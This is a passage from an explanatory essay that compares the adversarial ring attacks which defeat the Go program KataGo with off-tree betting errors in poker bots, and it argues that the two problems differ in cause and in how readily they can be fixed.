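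Wang and colleagues make only part of this comparison. They cite LBR as an earlier way to find a lower bound on exploitability, but note that it relies on poker-specific rules. They also report that Timbers and colleagues, who trained best responses to poker programs, used the same method to beat a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo adapts. The trained opponent won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits.

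Both Go papers suggest that CFR, the self-play method used for poker blueprints, might produce more robust programs. But CFR protects a program only within the game it solves. Full Cards, for example, was close to an equilibrium of its own small game but lost heavily to off-tree bets. If designers had to simplify Go before using CFR, they could create similar gaps.

Neither Go paper compares ring attacks with action translation. The comparison is an inference from how the programs work, and there is a strong argument against it. People wrote the translation rule, so anyone who knows the formula can predict its mistakes, and replacing the rule with search removes them. KataGo's error comes from what its network learned, and even Wu, who has examined it closely, says in the forum thread that his explanation is unproven. The solution to action translation's mistakes therefore gives little reason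 to expect one for KataGo's error.

Ring attacks are therefore not a form of the off-tree problem. A closer poker equivalent would be an error in a value network like DeepStack's. DeepStack's tests against LBR and professionals were not designed to find such an error, and finding one might take far more effort than those tests did. KataGo's adversary had to train for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor before it could reliably beat KataGo when KataGo ran long searches.
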